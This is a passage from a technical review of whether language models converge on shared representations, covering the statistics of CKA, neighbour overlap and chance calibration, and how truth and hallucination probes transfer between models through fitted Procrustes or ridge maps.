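The paper then compared vision models processing 1,024 images from Wikipedia with language models processing the images' captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its neighbours among the captions matched a vision model's neighbours among the images. The overlap reached only about 0.16, where 1 would be complete agreement. The paper leaves open whether that is strong alignment plus noise or weak alignment with major differences unexplained.

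Neither experiment compares two language models. Huh and colleagues also averaged activations over all the tokens in a caption, whereas researchers studying truth usually use the last token of a statement. When Huh and colleagues tried the last token alone, they found no strong alignment with vision. The hypothesis might therefore hold for averaged activations but not for the ones used for truth probes.

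### Does the trend survive correction for chance?

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that large models score higher partly for statistical reasons. CKA is above zero even for unrelated representations. If one pairs the texts at random, the expected score, in the form that Shi and colleagues give, is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{CKA}] = \frac{\sqrt{D_A D_B}}{n-1},$$

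where $D$ is a model's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions over which its activations spread. With 1,024 texts, two models with an effective dimension of 50 would score 0.05 by chance, and two with an effective dimension of 300 would score 0.29. Wider models tend to have higher chance scores, so CKA can rise with size when nothing is converging. The chance level for neighbour overlap is $k/(n-1)$, about 0.01 here, whatever the width.

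Depth adds to the problem because Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the best score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so their best score will be higher by chance alone.

The correction is to shuffle the captions so that each goes with a random image, then repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. Doing this many times gives a threshold $\tau$ that only 5% of shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

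$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right),$$

which is zero for anything chance could easily produce and still 1 for a perfect match. Gröger and colleagues applied it to 204 pairs of one vision model and one language model. Before calibration, linear CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability, and afterwards 0.45. For neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are converging on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the overall geometry, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

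Shi and colleagues reply that the correction can remove a real trend. The threshold depends mostly on the layers with the highest chance scores, which may not be the layers where the two models match. Suppose a small language model's best score is 0.40 and a larger one's is 0.50, and their highest chance scores at any layer are 0.10 and 0.30, respectively. The calibrated scores are about 0.33 and 0.29, so the larger model now looks less similar to the vision model, even if its best-matching layer had a chance score of only 0.10.

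This seems to happen in practice. Shi and colleagues measured the correlation between CKA and model size within four families of language model. When they calibrated the best score, the correlation fell from 0.68 to −0.85 in LLaMA-1, from 0.88 to 0.18 in OpenLLaMA and from 0.89 to −0.02 in BLOOMZ, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 in Pythia. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the trend kept its sign after calibration in all four families. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

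The question does seem open, since Shi and colleagues' own results don't establish convergence either. They had only three sizes of LLaMA-1 and of OpenLLaMA, too few for a trend to be statistically significant. They also predicted that calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum would preserve the LLaMA-1 trend, but it reversed. The most worrying result is the effect of preprocessing. Huh and colleagues had clipped extreme values before comparing activations. When Shi and colleagues skipped the clipping, the BLOOMZ trends at the middle layer went from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. So even the trend in neighbour overlap, which had survived calibration, can reverse because of a small technical choice.

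### Neighbours, distances and the size of the test set

CKA differs from neighbour overlap in two ways: it uses all pairs of texts rather than only close ones, and it requires similarities to match in size rather than only comparing which texts are neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these differences with a global score that does not require distances to match in size. The score is the share of links that two models' minimum spanning trees have in common, where a minimum spanning tree is the set of $n-1$ links that connects all $n$ inputs with the least total length. This share rose with capability, even after calibration.

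They then gave each shared link or neighbour less weight the more its length differed between the models:

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log d_A - \log d_B|}{t}\right),$$

where each model's distances are first put on a common scale and a smaller $t$ is stricter. At $t = 0.1$, a link that is 10% longer in one model counts for 0.39. At that setting, neighbour overlap kept 39% of its unweighted value and tree overlap kept 35%. As $t$ fell further, the rise with capability flattened out for both. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, and much less on how far apart they are.

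The claim about distances is more convincing than the claim about global structure. Shi and colleagues point out that a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In their data, about 88% of the links shared by two models' trees were of this kind. Tree overlap is thus mostly neighbour overlap with $k = 1$, which would explain why the two scores correlated at 0.97 across model pairs in You and colleagues' data.

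Koepke and colleagues raise a different objection to neighbour overlap. Among only 1,024 captions, the ten nearest to a photo's caption may have little in common with it, because the set contains nothing closer. When they enlarged the set to 15 million, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap between two vision models or two language models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets. They take this to mean that vision and language models agree on broad categories but organize the details differently.

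Shi and colleagues show that part of that drop comes from the change of scale, since comparing the ten nearest neighbours among millions is a much finer test than comparing the ten nearest among a thousand. When the number of neighbours grows with the set, the overlap stays about the same. A finer test doesn't necessarily lower the score, though, since overlap between Pythia models that differ only in their random seed hardly changed as the set grew.

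The relationship between capability and alignment has also weakened in newer models. Koepke and colleagues repeated the original test with 55 language models and checked whether the old trend line predicted the newer models' alignment with vision models. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, it was less accurate than guessing the newer models' average alignment. On two benchmarks from the original study, which are closer to plain text prediction, the trend partly continued.

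Language models are much more alike than this dispute might suggest. Koepke and colleagues gave six of them captions of images from the same category, so that broad differences in subject could not raise the score. RSA scores between models of different families ranged from 0.94 to 0.98. If that holds for other text, language models already arrange sentences in nearly the same pattern, which leaves little room for further convergence, at least by this measure.

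### High scores in untrained models

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) ran 800 questions on mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions through 14 language models from eight families, and measured the CKA between models at the last token. They repeated this with randomly weighted versions of the models. Average CKA was 0.864 between the random models and 0.612 between the trained ones. Neighbour overlap showed the same pattern, at 0.592 for random models and 0.435 for trained ones. Usama and Chang infer that the models' representations start out similar and training makes them less so, which they call the opposite of what the Platonic hypothesis implies.

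The figure for trained models depends heavily on how it is measured. In the same paper, trained models score 0.897 on the questions that most of them get wrong and 0.830 on the ones most get right. They score 0.875 in the layers before a model's answer becomes readable and 0.274 in the layers after. An average over all layers could easily be near 0.612. If so, trained models are about as similar as random ones in the earlier layers, and training makes them less similar only in the later layers. The number of questions may also affect the scores, because each difficulty group had little more than 200 of the 800 questions, and the chance level of CKA rises as the number of texts falls.

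Random models can be this similar because a transformer with random weights still mixes together the tokens it receives, so two prompts with many words in common will tend to get similar activations in any such network. The four sets of questions also differ in length and format, which could be enough to sort them into the same groups in every model, even without any learning.

Shuffling the pairs doesn't correct for the similarity between random networks. Two random networks produce more similar representations when they process the same texts than when they process unrelated ones, so a score of 0.864 would easily pass Gröger and colleagues' test. Measuring what models have learned in common requires a second baseline, from untrained networks of the same design.

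Bao and colleagues' control experiment suggests that random models have little or no readable truth signal, yet their representations have a CKA of 0.864 with one another. Models could therefore score this high without representing truth at all.

Testing convergence requires comparing weaker trained models with stronger ones, which the random baseline doesn't do. Usama and Chang provide a little evidence of this kind by repeating part of the analysis with models of 70 and 72 billion parameters. CKA was 0.901 on hard questions and 0.839 on easy ones, within 0.01 of the figures for models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. This gives no sign that similarity grows with model size, but the comparison includes only two large models and uses uncalibrated scores.

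### Why a high score says little about truth

Suppose a model's activations vary along eleven uncorrelated directions. Ten encode topics and account for 9.5% of the variance each, while the eleventh encodes truth and accounts for the remaining 5%. If we delete the truth direction from a copy of the activations, a truth probe on the copy can do no better than chance.

The covariance form of CKA makes the comparison easy. Each direction contributes the square of its variance, and only the ten topic directions appear in both versions:

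$$\text{CKA} = \frac{10(0.095)^2}{\sqrt{10(0.095)^2 + (0.05)^2}\,\sqrt{10(0.095)^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.09025}{0.09275}} \approx 0.986.$$

The CKA score is almost perfect even though only one of the models represents truth. Squaring the variances makes this worse by reducing a feature with 5% of the variance to less than 3% of the total weight. If truth held 1% of the variance and the topics shared the rest equally, deleting truth would leave CKA at 0.9995.

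CKA can also be close to zero when two models encode truth identically. If truth again accounts for 5% of the variance in each model, but one model's ten topic directions are unrelated to the other's, the numerator is $(0.05)^2$ and the denominator is 0.09275, so CKA is about 0.03.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, measured a similar effect in BERT, an early language model. They deleted directions from its last layer one at a time, starting with those that held the least variance, and compared what was left with the original. They had to delete 97% of the directions before CKA fell below its value for two copies of BERT trained from different random seeds. By then, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling positive film reviews from negative ones had dropped from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. A score based on how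 well a rotation fits one set of activations to the other did better, but it also failed to detect a fall to about 70%.

Truth may account for a different amount of variance than sentiment does, and the amount depends on the texts. If the texts are all short statements about cities and half are false, truth could be one of the largest differences between them. In ordinary text, it probably accounts for little of the variance. Koepke and colleagues found that three directions accounted for 80% of the weight in CKA when they compared vision and language models, and there is no reason to expect truth to be one of them.

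RSA gives each pair of texts equal weight, but the distance between two texts still depends mostly on topic. Neighbour overlap may be more sensitive, because a text's nearest neighbours usually share its topic, so smaller differences determine which are closest. Whether truth is one of those differences depends on the texts. If the set contains no false statements, even perfect neighbour overlap doesn't show whether the models represent truth similarly.

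Inferring content from similarity also faces a philosophical objection. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that no similarity score can show what an internal state represents. They draw on Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. If a horse in poor light sets off the same brain state as a dog, correlation alone can't establish that the state means "dog" and not "dog or badly lit horse". Similarly, a state that tracks truth on a set of simple statements also tracks how familiar they are and how often people say them. Two models could match perfectly on that state, and the match would not show whether it represents truth, familiarity or frequency. Landau and Keren think finding out requires knowing how the rest of the model uses the state.

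### Aiming a score at truth

One can make these scores more informative about truth by changing the texts and the baseline. The texts should come in matched pairs, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan". But subtracting one activation from the other doesn't isolate truth, because the sentences also name different countries. Four sentences do better. Write $h(\text{Paris, France})$ for the activation of "Paris is in France", and so on, and compute

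$$h(\text{Paris, France}) - h(\text{Paris, Japan}) - h(\text{Tokyo, France}) + h(\text{Tokyo, Japan}).$$

Any part of the activation that depends only on the city or only on the country cancels. What remains depends on whether the city and country match. In these sentences, they match exactly when the sentence is true, but adding versions with "not" would separate matching from truth.

Topic differences between the groups also need to be removed. One option is to calculate the score separately for each topic and average the results, as Koepke and colleagues do for categories of image. Another is to use regression, as Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) do in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*. They adjust each model's table of similarities for similarities already present in the inputs, then apply CKA or RSA to what is left. They prove that rotating the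 activations or scaling them all equally still doesn't change the score. In the example with eleven directions, removing the topics would leave only truth. The score would be 1 for two models that share it, and there would be nothing left to compare in the copy without truth.

The baseline should remove the correspondence between the models' truth labels and keep everything else the same. A good way to do this is to take each matched pair of true and false statements and randomly choose whether to swap their activations in one model. Each pair keeps its topic, but the labels no longer correspond across models. This is better than shuffling whole texts, which also destroys the match in topics, so a score can beat chance just because both models represent topics similarly.

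In the example, two models that share all eleven directions have a CKA of 1. After the swaps, their truth directions are uncorrelated, so the score falls to $0.09025/0.09275$, or about 0.973. For the copy with no truth direction, CKA is 0.986 both before and after the swaps. The raw scores of 1 and 0.986 are close, but the swaps lower the score only for the models that share a truth direction. The method still requires balanced wording, because swapping the activations also breaks any other match between the models in how they encode the difference between "France" and "Japan".

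If a score isolates truth completely, so that the activations retain only whether each statement is true or false, each model's table of similarities records only which statements have the same label. Any two models with a readable truth signal would then get a high score, which would show only that truth is readable in both. Training a separate probe on each model would show that more easily.

A more informative comparison needs several kinds of statement. One could find a truth direction within each model for each kind, for example for cities, translations, arithmetic, negated statements, fiction and ethics. Six kinds give 15 pairs of directions in each model, each with a cosine. If the same pairs have high cosines in both models, the models organize truth in a similar way. This comparison would need no map between the models. Ying and colleagues' weighted cosine would suit it better than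 the ordinary one.

Azizian and colleagues' results come close to this, since most of the cosines between their tasks' truth directions were low in all three model families. But low cosines are weak evidence that models organize truth alike, because unrelated directions would also produce them. It would be stronger evidence if the same pairs of tasks had higher cosines than the rest in each model.

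The similarity studies offer less evidence about truth. Huh and colleagues, Gröger and colleagues and You and colleagues compared captions with images or video, so their scores contain no contrast between true and false statements. Usama and Chang come closest to testing that contrast, because 200 of their questions were from TruthfulQA. On those questions, CKA between models was 0.084 higher when most models answered wrongly than when most answered correctly. This suggests that models are at least as similar when they are wrong as when they are right. But the activations came from the questions, before any model had answered, and a question is neither true nor false. The difference could reflect the topics or wording of the harder questions.

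## Carrying a truth probe through a map fitted between two models

A similarity score depends on everything two models represent about a set of texts. Moving a truth probe from one model to the other is a more specific test, because only the directions the probe uses have to correspond. The simplest method, applying the probe unchanged, fails.

In a pilot study for *CHORD*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes trained on one model work directly on others. They used three models of about 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Ministral families, whose activations have the same width, so a probe from one can score the others. Using seven datasets, from trivia to coding, they trained three kinds of detector, including the mean-difference probe, to separate hallucinated answers from truthful ones. All three did well on the model they were trained on but fell nearly to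 chance on the other two. In a related experiment, a small neural network trained on one model's raw activations scored between 0.47 and 0.52 on another model in all five pairs tested.

The pilot's failure shows only that the three models' axes do not line up. Deng and colleagues take it as evidence that detectors learn rules specific to one model, but each model's axes are arbitrary, so the same failure would occur even if all three represented truth identically. Learning more requires first estimating how the axes correspond.

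### The procedure

Two papers from November 2026 do this with similar steps.

1. Choose a set of anchors, which are texts without truth labels, and run them through both models. Alpman and Altun used 600 sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. Sadeghi and Becker used 12,800 texts from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles.
2. Choose one layer in each model at the same relative depth. At 60% depth, this is the 19th layer of a 32-layer model and the 29th of a 48-layer model. Fixing the depth in advance matters, because a search for the best pair of layers would need truth labels from the second model.
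3. Record the activation at the last token of each anchor, and subtract each model's average.
4. Fit a map between the two sets of activations.
5. Train a probe on labelled statements in the first model, and carry it through the map.
6. Score the second model's activations on held-out statements, and compare the result with a native probe.

Fitting the map uses no truth labels, and with neutral anchors it also uses no statements chosen for being true or false.

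### Two kinds of map

Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the centred activations of anchor $i$ in models A and B. A Procrustes map is the rotation or reflection $R$ that minimizes

$$\sum_i \lVert b_i - R a_i\rVert^2 .$$

When the widths are equal, $R$ preserves lengths, so minimizing this is the same as maximizing $\sum_i b_i^\top R a_i$. The solution uses the table of how A's coordinates vary together with B's,

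$$C = \sum_i b_i a_i^\top = U S V^\top, \qquad R = U V^\top,$$

where $USV^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of $C$. This decomposition finds pairs of directions, one in each model, that vary together across the anchors. The map then sends each direction in A to its partner in B. To see why this is optimal, write the quantity to maximize as $\operatorname{tr}(S\,U^\top R V)$. The matrix $U^\top R V$ is itself a rotation or reflection, so no entry on its diagonal can exceed 1, and all of them equal 1 when $R = UV^\top$.

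If the models have different widths, the same formula pairs as many directions as the narrower model has. The number of anchors also limits the map, because 600 anchors span at most 599 directions after centring. Any part of a probe outside those directions is discarded.

Ridge regression is the main alternative. It allows any matrix $M$ but penalizes large entries:

$$\min_M \sum_i \lVert b_i - M a_i\rVert^2 + \alpha\lVert M\rVert_F^2, \qquad M = C\Big(\sum_i a_i a_i^\top + \alpha I\Big)^{-1}.$$

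A map between two models of width 4,096 has nearly 17 million entries, but 600 anchors provide only about 2.5 million target values. Without the penalty, the fit would therefore have no unique solution. Researchers choose $\alpha$ by checking the fit on anchors left out of the training set.

A ridge map, unlike a rotation, can stretch some directions and shrink others. This lets it fit more kinds of relationship between two models, but it also means a probe and a displacement no longer transfer in the same way.

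### Why probes and displacements transfer differently

A displacement is a change in an activation, such as the one steering adds. If A's activation changes from $h$ to $h + \delta$, its image in B changes from $Mh$ to $Mh + M\delta$. The map therefore sends a displacement $\delta$ in A to $M\delta$ in B.

A probe is a rule for turning an activation into a score. To apply A's probe $w$ to an activation from B, one must first estimate what A's activation would have been. Let $N$ be the reverse map, from B to A. Then

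$$w^\top h_A \approx w^\top N h_B = (N^\top w)^\top h_B,$$

so the probe becomes $N^\top w$, the transpose of the reverse map applied to $w$.

Suppose the two models are related exactly by

$$h_B = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 0\\ 0 & 0.5\end{pmatrix} h_A .$$

The displacement (1, 1) becomes (2, 0.5). The reverse map halves the first coordinate and doubles the second, so the probe (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 2). Two activations show that this is the right choice:

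| Activation in A | Score of (1, 1) in A | Activation in B | Score of (0.5, 2) in B | Score of (2, 0.5) in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 4 | (6, 0.5) | 4 | 12.25 |
| (1, 4) | 5 | (2, 2) | 5 | 5 |

The correct rule reproduces A's scores exactly, while the wrong one ranks the two activations in the opposite order. If the map is a rotation $R$, its inverse is its transpose, so both rules give $Rw$.

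The choice of rule has a large effect in real models. Sadeghi and Becker used their ridge maps to carry probes into Gemma-3-12B under each rule. The probes retained 86–91% of the native probe's above-chance AUROC under the correct rule, but only between −10% and 17% when they were carried forward as if they were displacements. Researchers who used the wrong rule could easily have concluded that Gemma represents truth differently from other models.

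### How well truth probes transfer

Alpman and Altun tested 30 ordered pairs drawn from six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters: two Qwen, two Gemma, one Llama and one OLMo. For TruthfulQA, they trained on 300 labelled answers and tested on 300 answers to other questions. On the first 12 pairs, which include only the Qwen and Gemma models, transferred mean-difference probes had an AUROC of 0.82, against 0.87 for native ones. The median over all 30 pairs is 0.81.

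Some of those first 12 pairs join two models from the same family, such as the smaller and larger Gemma. The 18 pairs added later all join models from different families, yet their median retention was 87%, compared with 86% for the first group. This suggests that transfer doesn't depend on the two models having the same developer. The 30 pairs aren't independent tests, though, because they reuse the same six models.

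The probes also worked when carried through an intermediate model. The researchers carried probes from model A to model B, and then to model C, using different anchors for the two maps. On TruthfulQA, the median chain kept 96% of the above-chance performance of direct transfer from A to C, and the worst chain kept 63%.

Layer depth affected transfer much more than model family did. At half depth, three to five layers earlier, the transferred AUROC was only 0.67 for the first 12 pairs, with median retention of 59%, and 0.76 for the 18 later pairs, with median retention of 76%. In the first 12 pairs, probes for three other tasks, covering harmful requests and hard mathematics problems, retained about 95% or more at both depths. Truth probes still had a native AUROC of 0.81 at half depth, so most of the loss came from the transfer.

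One possible explanation is that models reach the same stage of processing at different relative depths. In Llama-3.1-8B, the general truth direction overtakes the direction that flips under negation at around half depth. If other models reach that point somewhat earlier or later, a map fitted at half depth would connect different stages of processing. Trying several target layers for each source layer would test this.

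Averaging probes from several models raised AUROC on TruthfulQA for all six target models, with a median gain of 0.018, and closed 44% of the gap to the native probe. For each target, Alpman and Altun took the mean-difference probes of every model outside its family, rotated each into the target's space, scaled them to equal length and averaged them. Adding a second source family helped more than adding a third. Combining averaging with 20,000 anchors raised the median AUROC to 0.84, or 92% retention, though the researchers chose this combination after seeing the other results.

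Averaging probes from many datasets within one model works the same way, keeping what the probes have in common and shrinking what is specific to each source. The gain suggests that some of the mismatch between a single pair of models comes from the source model rather than from a difference that all the other models share.

These results can overstate how useful a transferred probe is in practice. Alpman and Altun also counted how many labelled answers from the target model it would take to train a native probe that matched the transferred one. For TruthfulQA, it took about 21 with one source model, or 13 in a separate run, and about 27 with several sources. A probe transferred with 86% retention therefore saves about an afternoon of labelling, or less.

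Sadeghi and Becker worked with three models: LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Their probes adjust the mean difference $\Delta\mu$ for how much activations vary among statements with the same label. If $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within each label group, the probe is

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu .$$

When $\lambda$ is very large, this is the mean-difference probe. As $\lambda$ falls, the probe puts less weight on directions that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the label. Native probes worked best when $\lambda$ was near the average variance per coordinate, and reached 0.96–0.98.

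Retention after transfer was 81–91%, for truthfulness and sentiment alike. The lower figure of 65–79% comes from a different scale,

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC}),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If scores in each group follow a bell curve, $d'$ is the distance between the two averages divided by the spread within a group. Take the worst truthfulness pair, from LLaMA to Qwen. Retention of 81% corresponds to a fall from 0.96 to about 0.87. On the $d'$ scale, that is a fall from 2.5 to 1.6, so the probe loses about a third of its separation.

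The $d'$ scale also makes the two papers easier to compare. Alpman and Altun's transferred probe scored 0.82, against 0.87 for their native mean-difference probe, so it kept about 81% of $d'$. That is slightly more than the 65–79% that Sadeghi and Becker found for truthfulness and sentiment. But the mean-difference probe was a weak baseline, since a covariance-adjusted native probe reached 0.93 on the same answers. The transferred probe kept a little over 60% of that probe's $d'$. On this scale, both papers found substantial transfer, but also that a substantial part of the signal was lost.

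Sadeghi and Becker's maps explained 48–70% of the variance in held-out neutral text, but only 13–26% of the variance in the TruthfulQA answers. The probes still transferred well, so the maps must have connected directions relevant to truth while missing most of the other variation in the answers. The poor fit may also have caused some of the loss, so retention is closer to a lower bound on what the models share than to an estimate of it.

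### Why a better fit can mean worse transfer

Alpman and Altun found that fitting the anchors more closely made transfer worse. They compared Procrustes with five more flexible maps, including ridge regression and neural networks. At 600 anchors, the average cosine between a predicted activation and the real one was 0.60 for Procrustes and 0.71 for ridge regression. Transferred mean-difference probes scored 0.81 on TruthfulQA through the Procrustes map and 0.74 through the ridge map. A neural network trained from scratch also fitted the anchors better than Procrustes, but probes transferred through it scored 0.69.

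With a larger set of 20,000 anchors, Procrustes still transferred better than ridge regression. Its average AUROC over four tasks was 0.89, against 0.87 for ridge. Ridge fit the anchors better, explaining 66% of the variance in held-out anchors, while Procrustes explained 41% even with an overall scale factor added.

About 97% of the variance in the SQuAD activations used as anchors lies in a quarter of the directions they span. Fitting the other directions barely reduces the map's error, so ridge regression shrinks them. On average, it multiplied the strongest quarter of directions by 0.88 and the weakest quarter by 0.12. About 20% of the native TruthfulQA probe (by squared length) lies outside the strongest quarter.

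An invented example shows how much damage this can do. Suppose two models have identical activations, so the ideal map changes nothing. In neutral text, the first coordinate has a variance of 10 and the second a variance of 0.1. With a penalty of 1 per anchor, ridge regression multiplies the coordinates by

$$\frac{10}{10+1} \approx 0.91 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.1}{0.1+1}\approx 0.09 .$$

The map still reproduces 98% of the variance. Suppose true and false statements differ on average by (1, 1), with the same variances as before within each group. The mean-difference probe (1, 1) has an AUROC of 0.67. The map turns this probe into (0.91, 0.09), which relies almost entirely on the noisy coordinate and has an AUROC of 0.60. The map's error, only 2% of the variance, therefore removes more than 40% of the probe's above-chance performance.

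Alpman and Altun support this account with two measurements. The first is the cosine between the transferred probe and the target's own mean difference, averaged over the four tasks. With 20,000 anchors, it was 0.43 for Procrustes and 0.09 for ridge regression. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a low cosine can result from correctly following the probe rule. In the earlier example with (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2), the map was perfect, but the cosine between the transferred probe and B's own mean difference was only 0.47. The second measurement, the separation between the two groups' scores relative to their spread, is more convincing. It was 2.17 through Procrustes and 1.96 through ridge regression, a real but much smaller difference.

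### Where the two November papers disagree

Sadeghi and Becker found no such penalty for ridge regression. For truthfulness, retention was 81–91% with ridge maps and 80–93% with Procrustes. For sentiment, Procrustes did better than ridge in four pairs and clearly worse in the two that mapped into Gemma.

The papers also differ on which probe to transfer. Alpman and Altun recommend the plain mean difference and found that adjusting for covariance hurt transfer. Their results conflict with Sadeghi and Becker's even though both papers tested the same formula for this adjustment. With $\lambda$ equal to the average variance per coordinate, Alpman and Altun's TruthfulQA probes scored 0.93 natively and 0.74 after transfer, which is 56% retention. At about that setting, Sadeghi and Becker's probes retained 81–91%.

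Sadeghi and Becker found that mean-difference probes failed whenever Gemma was involved. Gemma-3-12B's own mean-difference probe reached an AUROC of only 0.60 for truthfulness, compared with 0.97 for its best covariance-adjusted probe. Its mean-difference probes scored between 0.52 and 0.58 when mapped into the other models. Alpman and Altun used newer Gemma models, whose own mean-difference probes scored 0.84 and 0.91.

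| | Alpman and Altun | Sadeghi and Becker |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 600 SQuAD sentences (up to 20,000 in some tests) | 12,800 WikiText-2 texts |
| Depth | 60% | About 44% |
| Input format | Chat format | Plain text |
| Labelled answers | 300 for training | Many more |
| Probe that transferred best | Mean difference | Covariance-adjusted |
| Ridge or Procrustes for truth | Procrustes clearly better | About equal |

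Sadeghi and Becker's covariance-adjusted probes also transferred well through Procrustes, so the choice of map can't explain why they did so well. Depth probably doesn't explain it either, because Alpman and Altun's probes got worse at a shallower layer, while Sadeghi and Becker used an even shallower one and got better results.

The number of anchors probably matters. Over four tasks, Alpman and Altun's logistic probes, which also adjust for covariance, improved from 0.82 to 0.86 as the anchors increased from 600 to 20,000, while mean-difference probes gained only 0.01. Covariance-adjusted probes put more weight on directions with little variance, and a map needs more text to learn those directions. But mean-difference probes still did better at 20,000 anchors, so the number of anchors explains only part of the gap between the two kinds of probe.

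The amount of labelled data is another possible explanation. A covariance estimated in thousands of dimensions from 300 answers is unstable. When Alpman and Altun trained strongly adjusted TruthfulQA probes on separate halves of the data, the two probes had a cosine similarity of about 0.18, compared with 0.95 for mean-difference probes. However, more labels made transfer worse in their tests. As the training set grew from 30 to 300 answers, a strongly adjusted probe improved from 0.83 to 0.89 on its own model but fell from 0.72 to 0.62 after transfer. The trend may reverse with thousands of answers, but neither paper tested that.

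Input format could also matter. In plain text, the last token is the end of the answer, but in the chat format it belongs to the template that opens the model's reply, so information about the statement has to reach that token before a probe can read it there. This might explain why Alpman and Altun's truth probes needed a deeper layer.

Sadeghi and Becker used the second model's labels to choose $\lambda$, so their transfer was not entirely label-free. This probably made little difference, since the best value was similar in all three models.

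How much a ridge map reduces a probe's performance may also depend on the type of probe. In the example with variances of 10 and 0.1, the ideal covariance-adjusted probe is (0.1, 10), with an AUROC of 0.99. Ridge regression turns it into (0.09, 0.91), which still relies mostly on the low-variance coordinate and scores 0.96. This probe loses 6% of its performance, while the mean-difference probe loses over 40% under the same map. Alpman and Altun's results at 600 anchors fit this pattern: switching from Procrustes to ridge lowered the four-task average by 0.03 for mean-difference probes and by 0.01 for logistic ones. At 20,000 anchors, however, the logistic probes lost slightly more. Settling the matter would require varying the anchors, labels and input format separately on the same models.

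### Anchors that include true and false answers

If neutral text provides too little information to align truth-related directions well, fitting the map on anchors that resemble the test questions should help. Alpman and Altun tried this with unlabelled answers to other TruthfulQA questions, and median AUROC through the Procrustes map rose from 0.81 to 0.86. Some of the gain came from the anchors sharing the test items' template.

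They also tried using ridge regression to predict the source probe's score directly from the target's activations, without fitting a full map. This scored 0.75 on TruthfulQA with SQuAD anchors, well below Procrustes, and 0.87 with TruthfulQA anchors, slightly above it. The disadvantage disappeared once the anchors varied along the directions that mattered, which supports their account of why ridge maps fail.

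Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition*, used this kind of anchor for a more elaborate detector, LOTUS. It summarizes a model's activations across nine layers and all the tokens of an answer, compresses the summary to 896 numbers, and passes them to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. The labels indicate whether the model's own answer was correct. Each model gets its own compression, so the 896 numbers mean different things in different models.

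To move a detector, Sharma and colleagues had both models read the same answers, written by the target model, and fitted a ridge map from the target's 896 numbers to the source's. They did this for Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B, on TruthfulQA and on TyDiQA, a dataset of questions about short passages:

| Transfer | Dataset | Trained on target | Transferred with map | Transferred without map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
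| Qwen to LLaMA | TruthfulQA | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Qwen to LLaMA | TyDiQA | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| LLaMA to Qwen | TruthfulQA | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| LLaMA to Qwen | TyDiQA | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.44 |

With the map, retention was between 84% and 95%. Without it, the detector was close to chance on TyDiQA and somewhat above chance on TruthfulQA. In contrast to the CHORD pilot, these results show that detectors that look specific to one model can transfer well once a map connects the two models' coordinate systems.

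A detector could get a high AUROC by recognizing which questions are hard. To check for this, Sharma and colleagues also compared right and wrong answers to the same question. The transferred detectors scored 0.78–0.85 on this test, within about four points of detectors trained on the target model, so the transfer preserved more than information about question difficulty.

These results are useful for building a detector, but they are weaker evidence of a shared representation than transfer through neutral text. When the anchors are right and wrong answers, the source detector's scores on them act as approximate labels. Regression can then find any direction in the target model that predicts those scores, whether or not it corresponds to the source's direction in other texts. In the extreme case, the source model only supplies labels, and success shows only that truth can be read from both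 models. With neutral anchors, the map has to match the right directions without such labels.

### Good transfer with different directions

Even when a probe transfers well through neutral text, it doesn't end up close to the native one. Alpman and Altun measured the cosine between transferred and native mean-difference probes and corrected it for noise. Two probes trained on separate halves of the same data differ by chance, so they split each model's training set in two and calculated

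$$\rho^* = \frac{\text{average cosine between models}}{\sqrt{(\text{cosine between halves in A})\times(\text{cosine between halves in B})}} .$$

They also corrected for the part of the probe that 600 anchors can't carry, which was 18% on TruthfulQA. A corrected result of 1 would mean that the only differences came from noise and missing anchors. The result for TruthfulQA was 0.37, which is far more than chance but still leaves the directions about 68 degrees apart. At half depth it was 0.15.

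The most extreme case involved probes that separated hard mathematics problems from easy ones, rather than truth probes. They had an uncorrected cosine of about 0.13 with the native probe but kept about 95% of its above-chance AUROC.

This is possible because a probe's performance depends on both how far apart it puts the two groups' average scores and how widely scores spread within each group. The cosine with the native mean difference affects only the separation between the averages. If the spread were the same in every direction, a cosine of 0.37 would reduce $d'$, the separation divided by the spread, to 37% of its native value, and AUROC would fall from 0.87 to about 0.66. The observed AUROC was 0.82, which requires the spread along the transferred probe to be less than half the spread along the native one. This is a rough calculation from medians, but it suggests that the transferred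 probe separates the averages much less than the native probe does, while its scores also vary much less within each group.

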